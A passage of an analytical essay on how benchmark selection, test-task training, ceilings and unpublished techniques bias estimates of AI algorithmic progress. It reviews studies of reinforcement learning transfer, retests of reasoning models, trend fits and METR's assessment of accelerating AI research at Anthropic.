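(The published table gives 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

Reinforcement learning raised scores by 26 points in mathematics and 21 in other reasoning, but this apparently near-complete transfer depends largely on one benchmark, ACPBench. It accounts for more than half of the 21 points, with a rise from 10.7% to 65.4%. Its questions were multiple choice, and 10.7% is lower than guessing would normally give, so the untrained model probably often failed to answer in the required form. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better formatting instead of better planning. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning gains less than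 10 points in other reasoning. Fine-tuning, also without ACPBench, gains almost nothing outside mathematics and loses about 25 points on the tasks that need little reasoning.

Huan and colleagues also tested models released by other groups. For each model, they divided the average relative improvement on other reasoning benchmarks by the improvement in mathematics. Across the 15 models in their detailed list, the median ratio is about 25%, with a range from −25% to 263%. These ratios are fragile because a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate an average of relative improvements.

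*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning against their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One coding model gained 30 points on coding and lost 23 points in other domains.

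Those 18 models differ in many ways besides their domain, so Hu and colleagues also trained three versions of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, coding, or questions that depend on specialist knowledge). Gains in mathematics and coding carried over to each other but not to law, finance or medicine. Training on specialist knowledge helped with mathematics and coding, but its gains did not spread well between specialist fields.

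The starting model may explain why reinforcement learning looks better in Huan and colleagues' experiment. It had not yet learned to follow instructions, so almost any further training could teach it useful general habits. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose starting models that could already follow instructions.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, obtained results that fit this explanation. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3, a Google model that had already been trained to follow instructions, on the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' experiment. Both models improved in mathematics, but in many other domains one got better and the other got worse. The models also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it does show that whether performance outside the training domain rises or falls can depend on the model.

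Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in Qwen's answers before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They suggest that training makes a model favour strategies that work on the training problems, which improves its performance on tasks that suit those strategies but worsens it on tasks that need a neglected one.

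The choice of metric can also determine whether a truthful report shows an improvement or a decline. After training, the models usually solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but often solved fewer when given 1,024 attempts and only one had to be correct.

Transfer was also uneven in other experiments. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found steady improvement on unfamiliar mathematics problems, marginal gains in coding and science, and worse results on logic puzzles for the larger models. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than fine-tuning did, but that gains outside mathematics were limited. All these experiments compare the same model before and after training, so a change of model can't explain why the gain shrinks from one domain to the next.

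Mathematics scores also seem unusually easy to improve by training on other domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on different domains and found that training outside mathematics also improved its MATH500 scores. Science scores improved less readily, and logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless the training covered those domains. If this holds for other models, a mathematics benchmark will overstate how broadly many techniques help, including those unrelated to mathematics.

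### Retests within mathematics

Gains can also shrink when the added benchmarks cover the same subject. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested openly available reasoning models on six mathematics benchmarks. They used the same software and hardware for every model and tuned the settings for each. To reduce the effect of chance, they ran the smaller tests ten times and the others three times.

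The smaller tests need repeated runs. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points between runs. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its average score over several runs by as much as 8 points.

The developers of OpenRS, a group of small models, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the retest, the three versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on the 2024 AIME, while their starting model scored 28.7%. None of the improvements was statistically significant. The tasks and models had not changed, so benchmark selection can't explain the shrinkage. The winner's curse may account for part of it, but Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original scores as averages over 32 attempts, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to be the whole explanation.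 Differences in hardware, software or settings probably contributed.

They also compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The next table gives each model's gain over its starting model, in percentage points. OpenThinker was fine-tuned on worked solutions, and the other four were trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Gain on 2024 AIME | Gain on 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 8.3 | 8.0 |
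| FastCuRL (1.5B) | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| LIMR (7B) | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | 18.2 | 18.7 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero lost their gains on new questions from the same contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting, meaning the methods had become tuned to the older test. The 2025 questions were also harder for these models, and a small improvement is difficult to detect with only 30 questions. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why Qwen's instruction-trained version of the same model scored 15 points below LIMR on the 2024 test and 3 points above it on the 2025 test.

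That instruction-trained version is also a stronger baseline. On MATH500, Oat-Zero raised the 7-billion-parameter starting model's score from 64.3% to 79.4%, but the instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. With the same technique, model family and questions, changing the baseline turns a gain of 15 points into a deficit of 3.5. Open Reasoner Zero, however, beat the corresponding instruction-trained model on five of the six benchmarks.

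Some gains held up well under careful retesting. DeepScaleR improved by about 8 points on both editions of the AIME. But Hu and colleagues found that the same model gained 5.1 points in mathematics and only 1.7 points in other domains, so its AIME improvement overstates how much the technique helps outside mathematics.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions also did well in the retests. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that it generalises better than reinforcement learning, while Huan and colleagues conclude the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested only mathematics, where OpenThinker's gain carried over fully to new questions. Huan and colleagues also tested conversation and instruction-following, where their fine-tuned models got much worse. Someone compiling only the mathematics results would therefore prefer fine-tuning and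 miss its worst effects.

Of these cases, OpenThinker2, the successor to OpenThinker, comes closest to direct evidence of benchmark selection. In the retest, it scored 15 to 23 points higher than OpenThinker on the AMC contest and both editions of the AIME, but 4 to 9 points lower on MATH500, OlympiadBench and a set of problems from the Minerva paper. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the developers had left the benchmarks with lower scores out of their blog post. They suspect that the developers' choice of training data had tuned the model to the reported benchmarks. It's unclear whether the developers had tested the model on the omitted benchmarks, but a reader of the blog post would have seen only the improvements.

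## How does the bias affect estimates of the rate of progress?

The effect of the bias on a trend estimate depends on how forecasters combine the gains and on whether the error grows over time. For example, if every year's published average is too high by the same factor, the line through the averages sits too high but rises at the right rate.

### Turning separate gains into a trend

Lifland and colleagues published their trend in March 2024. It covers the techniques available between May 2020 and October 2023.

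They first combined the gains within each kind of technique. WebGPT, the first tool on their list, had a gain of 8. RETRO had a gain of 2, which they raised to the power of only 0.2 because RETRO does much the same job as WebGPT. This gives 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. They raised Toolformer's gain of 7 to the power of 0.3, and 9 × 7^0.3 is about 16. Multiplying the three gains without these powers would have given 112.

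The table shows how the five category totals make up the last total, for October 2023. The category totals are ranked by size and discounted by 0.6 at each step.

| Category | Combined gain | Log gain | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 2.23 | 1 | 2.23 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 2.21 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| Prompting | 45 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 1.64 | 0.216 | 0.35 |
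| Tools | 16 | 1.20 | 0.1296 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | | 4.66 |

The total of about 4.7 orders of magnitude is a combined gain of roughly 45,000 times. A straight line through the totals for all dates rises by one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, per year.

The 0.6 is a guess, and the slope depends heavily on it. A value of 0.3 gives a slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, 0.45 gives 0.8, and 0.8 gives 1.6. Lifland and colleagues considered all of these defensible, although they range from a fourfold to a fortyfold gain per year.

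One reason they gave for a low value was that published gains come from tasks where the technique is useful, and techniques may not combine as well on other tasks. The discount therefore already allows for some of the bias. Their main evidence for a higher value came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Two scaffolding methods, ReAct and LATS, had gains of about 4 and 400 on it. Together they had a gain of about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two. But Lifland and colleagues noted that HotpotQA may suit scaffolding unusually well, so the evidence on how techniques combine may also come from a favourable benchmark.

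Their table has an unexplained jump in the running total for data, from 30 after InstructGPT to 134 in the next row. That row is for a technique in which a model writes its own coding puzzles and trains on the solutions. They gave this technique a power of 0, so by their rule it should add nothing, and no other row accounts for the increase. Without the jump, the October 2023 total would be 4.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4.7, and a line through totals recalculated from the table would rise by about 0.86 orders of magnitude per year instead of about 1.05.

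### What selection does to this trend

Suppose the published figures overstate every gain by a quarter of its published logarithm, so that a published 169-fold gain is really 47-fold. Every step of the calculation adds logarithms with fixed weights, so the total and the slope also fall by a quarter. The trend becomes 0.75 orders of magnitude per year, which is a factor of 5.6 instead of 10. Over three years, the combined gain grows by a factor of about 180 instead of 1,000.

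Suppose instead that every category total is twice as high as it should be. Halving a total removes 0.30 orders of magnitude, and the five weights add up to 2.31, so the combined total falls by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The slope also falls, by about 0.1 per year, because the table has only one category in May 2020 and all five by July 2022, and each new category adds its own error. After July 2022, a constant twofold error would not affect the slope.

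Errors can also build up within a category. Most of the 161 for solution choice comes from two kinds of verifier, with gains of 20 and 5. These gains are multiplied together at full value, so if each is double its true value, the category total is four times too high. Both were measured on mathematics benchmarks, the first on GSM8K and the second on MATH, with only a modest discount for other tasks. The ranking adds to the problem because it gives the most weight to the category with the largest published total, which may be so large because of selection.

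Correcting an overstated gain can also make the trend steeper. Few-shot prompting was the only technique on the list in May 2020, and Lifland and colleagues gave it a gain of 26, mostly because of one prominent benchmark. The logarithmic average of all nine results was about 6. Using 6 instead lowers the first total by 0.64 orders of magnitude but the last by only 0.12, because prompting is a small part of the later totals. This raises the slope from about 1.05 to about 1.2. Selection inflates this kind of trend only if it inflates the later totals more than the earlier ones.

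The trend also reflects both better techniques and greater spending. Chain-of-thought prompting increased the cost of running a model about tenfold, while LATS, the latest scaffolding method in the table, increased it about 160-fold, exceeding the hundredfold limit Lifland and colleagues had set. They recognised that rising spending made their slope steeper, but expected the techniques missing from their list to roughly offset this.

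### Following models on the same benchmarks

Another way to estimate progress is to test successive models on the same benchmarks and see how their scores change. If the benchmarks overstate every model's capability by the same amount, the error disappears when we subtract an earlier score from a later one. In general:

measured slope = true slope + yearly change in the bias

Suppose capability really grows by one order of magnitude per year. A constant bias of 0.5 orders of magnitude leaves the measured slope at 1, but a bias that grows from 0.2 to 0.8 over three years raises it to 1.2.

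The bias can change over time even if the same benchmarks are used throughout. If models improve faster on easily checked tasks than on other work, a fixed set of easily checked tasks becomes less representative every year. The estimated rate of progress is then too high for typical tasks, even if it is accurate for the tasks in the benchmarks.

In practice, nobody can use the same benchmarks for long, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100% on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

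score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. On a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 2, a model with capability 1 should score 50%, one with capability 1.5 should score 73%, and one with capability 2 should score 88%. A computer finds the values that best match all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect their benchmarks.

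The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks. They estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability each year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

They removed one source of bias by leaving out systems heavily optimised for a single benchmark, such as the many programs built around models to score well on SWE-bench Verified. An average of published gains, by contrast, consists largely of such results. However, when a model had several scores from different test settings, they kept the highest. This slightly steepens the trend if people try more settings on newer models.

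### What selection remains

The benchmarks still lean towards some kinds of work. Epoch AI gives priority to tests that are economically relevant, widely used and not yet solved. It runs five tests itself, which must also be easy to run, and three of them are mathematics tests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the full set probably favours mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all useful work.

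To test how much the trend depended on particular benchmarks, researchers re-estimated it 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median slope was 0.54 units per year, and 95% of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So no small group of benchmarks drives the trend. But every random subset comes from the same collection, so this check cannot detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

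People also often design benchmarks to be hard for current models. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* points out that this can exaggerate the progress of later models, and gives Humanity's Last Exam as an example. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of a pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the test makers discard every question the first model gets right, that model scores 0% on the rest and the second scores 50%. If the second model came out later, its score would look like a leap in capability. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it recurs with each new benchmark built this way.

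The 38 benchmarks exclude Humanity's Last Exam but include SimpleBench, which its makers present as a test on which ordinary people do better than the leading models. Older models' scores on other benchmarks limit the distortion from including it, because each model's capability estimate has to fit all of that model's scores at once.

Missing scores can bias estimates of a model's capability when they are not missing at random. A model may do better than its overall capability predicts on some benchmarks and worse on others. If its developer publishes only the better scores and nobody else runs the other benchmarks, the model's estimated capability will be too high. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick scores, and reduces the problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

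Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this selection by comparing nine benchmarks that a leading AI company had reported at least once with ten that none had reported, all from 2024 or later. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this with a sixth of a year's progress, although at 0.55 units per year it is closer to a fifth. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result may be due to chance.

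With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate bias. It also measures the size of the gap, whereas the bias in a trend depends on how the gap changes over time. If the gap had grown from zero to 0.12 over two years, it would account for 0.06 of the 0.55 units per year, or about a tenth of the measured progress.

The same small error matters more when someone converts capability into training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that at fixed compute, better algorithms and data raised capability by 0.297 units per year. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated that capability rises by 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Together, these estimates imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. If 0.06 of the 0.297 comes from a growing bias, that factor falls to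 about 4.

Changes in the rate of progress are even harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that progress roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year, but their method also indicated an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. According to Epoch AI, its updated index for the best models has risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning training. Bias could produce such a change only if it grew over time. Reasoning training works best on easily checked tasks, which are common among the benchmarks, so some of the acceleration may not extend to other work.

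Even the order of the leading models depends on the mix of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the overall index. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable led by 167 to 164.

### Is progress sixtyfold per year?

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The estimate is of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which matters for risk because it affects how soon less wealthy groups can train a model as capable as today's best. This rate differs from the rate at which the best models improve, partly because developers who are catching up can train on the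 answers of existing models.

MIRI's analysis uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on this index, the analysis identifies the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute. For models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average of the slopes was 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or nearly sixtyfold, while the median was sixteenfold. The analysis's overall estimate was twentyfold per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

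The gap between sixteen and sixty comes largely from one index score, 45, where the line implies a 30,000-fold improvement per year. Without that score, the weighted average is about 25. Estimates can be this extreme because each line has only a few models and may cover only a few months. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out in 2025 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the improvement would be 5¹²-fold, or more than 200 million-fold.

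The choice of benchmarks also favours later models. The index gives considerable weight to recent tests, including tests of AI agents using tools. Few developers were training models for such work in 2023, so the older models start from a low score. This comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to know how cheaply developers can now match an old model on today's tasks, but it is less suitable for measuring progress on the tasks people cared about in 2023.

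Critics of the sixtyfold estimate objected that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to benchmarks, and that more test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make the bias grow. If tuning raises scores each year by as much as tripling training compute would, the sixtyfold estimate falls to twentyfold and the sixteenfold estimate to about fivefold.

### Giving every model the same practice

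In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this kind of preparation matters. They call it training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a benchmark requires when choosing training data. For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions without using any from the benchmark itself. The researchers regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

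Researchers tested 56 openly available models that had received only their initial training, and grouped them by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. Around that time, developers began describing practices such as adding instructions and worked answers to the initial training data. With the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

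The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and retested them. The material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a percentage point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved much more because they had previously had less of this practice.

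To check whether the fine-tuning had simply erased a real advantage of the newer models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create the same advantage in older ones. They fine-tuned a set of older models and compared them with unmodified copies. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead of the newer models. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the difference between them.

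Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally test which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. In that format, newer models had almost no lead. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. MMLU normally shows the options, and removing them almost eliminated the newer models' lead. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not seem to have more knowledge. Leaked test questions are also unlikely to explain the lead, since the content of the questions stayed the same.

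Equal practice removed at least four fifths of the apparent progress on both MMLU and GSM8K. Progress was measured as the area between two curves that show, for each amount of compute, the best score before November 2023 and the best score overall. With equal practice, this area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

This could happen without developers hiding any results, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran every test themselves. The benchmarks became less representative as developers prepared their models for the skills being tested. Practice with multiple choice or mathematics raises scores on every benchmark of that kind, including ones that no company reports. This helps explain why Ho and colleagues found so little difference between reported and unreported benchmarks.

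The 19 points on GSM8K partly reflect a real improvement, because a model that can already solve mathematics problems is more useful than one that must first train on 600,000 examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that four fifths of all recent AI progress is illusory. The lead on MMLU is less valuable, since few people need a model that is good at multiple choice. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, and all the models came out before reasoning models became widespread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 models trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and on five other benchmarks.

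### Estimates and replies since then

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated slower progress, about 3.5-fold a year, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to see how training compute affects the length of tasks models can complete.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, first author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was that software improvements reduce the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He agreed that tuning to benchmarks makes progress look faster than it is, but thought the correction should be small because models generalise to some extent, though he had no precise way to measure it. The next table compares his guess with the other estimates.

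| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others are personal judgements or the spread between methods. They overlap so much that a growing bias worth a factor of two per year would be hard to notice. The estimates also share much of their data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be.

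*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that better learning algorithms have probably reduced the compute needed for training less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the switch to Transformers and the correction of a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and data. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including answers from larger models.

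The post checks this view against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, a factor of 8 to better data, and the rest to algorithms and more efficient use of the hardware. Without the cheaper hardware, the improvement is a hundredfold, or a little less than twofold per year.

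This breakdown is a guess by someone who claims no expertise, but it shows how the choice of test affects the rate. Nanochat was trained on educational text, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Training on educational text helps with tests of reasoning and knowledge, but would probably help less with predicting ordinary web pages.

Data on newer models may not settle the matter, because the necessary information is becoming scarcer. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public information on 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. (A model's time horizon is the time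 a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.) Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme, so any bias in METR's choice of tasks would affect most of the evidence.

Costa also compared the first version of METR's test with its successor, using seven models that had been tested on both. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Joining the two sets of results without adjusting for this would make progress appear to speed up by about a fifth when the test changed, even if models kept improving at the same rate. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for this apparent speed-up is wide, from 2% to 39%.

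## When do published results understate gains?

A single published figure can contain errors that make a gain look too small, alongside the inflation caused by selective benchmarks and practice on test-like questions. For example, a gain of "above 26" for a verifier on grade-school mathematics may be too low for grade-school mathematics and still far too high for typical tasks.

### Lower bounds

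In Davidson and colleagues' summary table, 11 of the 16 rows include a gain marked only as a minimum, so the true gain could be much larger.

How far the published minimum understates the true gain depends on which plain models the researchers had. Suppose the larger of two plain models used nine times as much training compute as the smaller, as with the two largest PaLM models. If a model with the technique beats the smaller one but loses to the larger, its true gain is between one and nine times the published minimum. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the minimum is too low by a factor of √9, or 3, on average. If the model beats the largest plain model, the researchers can't put an upper limit on the gain.

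With the scaffolding method LATS, GPT-3.5 scored 86.9% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Plain GPT-4, which took roughly ten times as much compute to train, averaged 79% across four papers, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in training compute. Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to plain models' scores and estimated a gain of about 20 times, twice the minimum. The minimum is shaky, because one of the four papers gave GPT-4 a score of 87%. That score alone would have put GPT-4 slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 with LATS, and the comparison would not have given a minimum.

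### Scores near the maximum

The same data show how a ceiling can hide improvement. LATS raised GPT-3.5's score by 38.8 points, from 48.1% to 86.9%, but raised GPT-4's by only 15.4 points, from 79% to 94.4%. It removed about three quarters of the errors in both cases, so GPT-4 gained fewer points because it had fewer errors to begin with.

Converting points into compute doesn't solve the problem, because no technique can show any gain once the plain model has a perfect score.

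The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100% because some questions are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adjusts for this on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It subtracts the score a model would get by guessing, then divides by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing score. If guessing gives 25% and the highest achievable score is 95%, a technique that raises the raw score from 88% to 92% seems to remove a third of the errors. After the adjustment, the scores are 90% and 95.7%, so the technique has removed more than half of the avoidable errors.

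Models now reach benchmark ceilings quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models could reproduce about 20% of the published results in CORE-Bench in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR's time horizon test also has a ceiling. METR could report only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of the test's tasks. If a new technique had doubled that model's horizon, METR might have had to report the same figure. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

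### Tasks that plain models can't do

Some techniques make new kinds of tasks possible. A model without internet access can't book a train ticket, however much compute its developers spend on training, so the compute-equivalent gain from internet access on that task is infinite. Lifland and colleagues made a similar point about GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote. They thought that without internet access, it would be very hard to get GPT-6 to beat an internet-connected GPT-4 on tasks that require acting online.

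When a technique makes a task possible for the first time, its gain on that task is infinite and can't be averaged with finite gains, so people compiling results usually leave the task out. Suppose a technique has gains of 2, 5 and 10 on three benchmarks and makes a fourth possible. The geometric mean of the three gains is 4.6. Counting the fourth as a gain of 1,000 would raise the mean to 18. The 1,000 is arbitrary, but leaving the task out is equivalent to assuming a gain of 4.6, which is hard to defend for a task that was previously impossible.

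Other agent programs are left out because nobody published the comparisons needed to estimate their gains. Davidson and colleagues found too little data to calculate a gain for Tree of Thoughts, which searches among several possible next steps in a model's reasoning, or for Parsel, which splits a programming task into small functions and tests combinations of them. Parsel did improve performance, with a 75% higher pass rate than sampling answers directly from the coding models AlphaCode or Codex. Lifland and colleagues later found usable scores on HumanEval and estimated a gain of about 7 for Parsel combined with a method for generating test cases.

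The underlying model still limits how often an agent succeeds, so it would also be a mistake to treat newly possible tasks as infinite gains. Lifland and colleagues doubted that any post-training enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. For newly possible tasks, success rates with and without the technique are more informative than a multiplier, and Lifland and colleagues recommended that future work mostly track these raw scores.

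### Gains that grow with scale

A technique can also look weak because researchers tested it on a small model. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the model sizes used in the paper that introduced the technique. They note that chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and that many techniques work only in large enough models.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, describes an experiment to separate improvements that work at any size from those that need a lot of compute. Josephson's team built a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and estimated how much more compute it would need to predict web text equally well without each improvement. Three improvements that developers use in both small and large models (LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention) had a combined gain of about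 3.5.

Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, had a training gain of about 1, meaning no improvement. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem. Developers of larger models such as PaLM later adopted it because memory had become a constraint. Anyone compiling gains from the 2019 tests would have recorded almost no benefit. However, saving memory mostly makes a model cheaper to run and doesn't directly improve its predictions, so Josephson's measure could miss the benefit at any model size.

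Josephson gives a gain of 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale, a figure taken from earlier research. The team tested only one size of model, so the experiment could not show a gain growing with size. The team also classified improvements partly by which published models used them. The comparison between Transformers and LSTMs is more direct, since the gain rose from 6.3 to 26 as compute increased thirtyfold. If the gain kept growing at that rate, each further tenfold increase in compute would multiply it by about 2.6. A test with a thousandth of a leading model's compute would then understate the gain for that model by a factor of about 18.

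These improvements all concern initial training. Josephson's team did not study prompting, fine-tuning or other post-training enhancements, which can become less useful with scale. Lifland and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 benefited less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. A small-scale test can therefore overstate or understate the gain at larger scales, and only results at several scales can show which.

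### Methods that companies keep secret

A company that discovers a valuable technique has a reason not to publish it, and the reason gets stronger as the gain gets larger. This counteracts the usual preference for publishing impressive results. Suppose gains have a typical value of 3 and a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. If developers withheld every gain above 10, they would hold back about 15% of results, and the average published gain would fall to 2.2.

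Small secret improvements can add up to a large gain. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to save training compute. He says many of these have gains of about 1.2, some about 2, and a few about 10. Ten secret improvements of 1.2 would give a total gain of about 6 if they combined fully. Leaving them out would make an estimate of total progress too low. It would also make the average gain per technique too high, because 1.2 is smaller than nearly every gain in the published surveys.

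METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders an unusually close look at a company's internal progress in November 2026. METR's staff reviewed internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

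METR thought progress could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast as in the baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the public results understated progress slightly.

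According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of its apparent acceleration an artefact. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them could hide a real acceleration.

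METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. This is good evidence that Anthropic has unpublished knowledge that it considers valuable to competitors. We cannot tell from the redactions how much of that knowledge is about techniques, as opposed to plans or data about training, or how large a gain any technique produces.

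Faster progress doesn't show how large individual gains are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and improvements that make compute more effective. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and compute kept growing at the same rate, those improvements would have to accumulate three times as fast to double overall progress. (Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, suggests 2.5 to 3 times.) Anthropic could achieve that by finding three times as many small improvements, even if the average gain didn't increase. Most of the public evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration on other work could be smaller.

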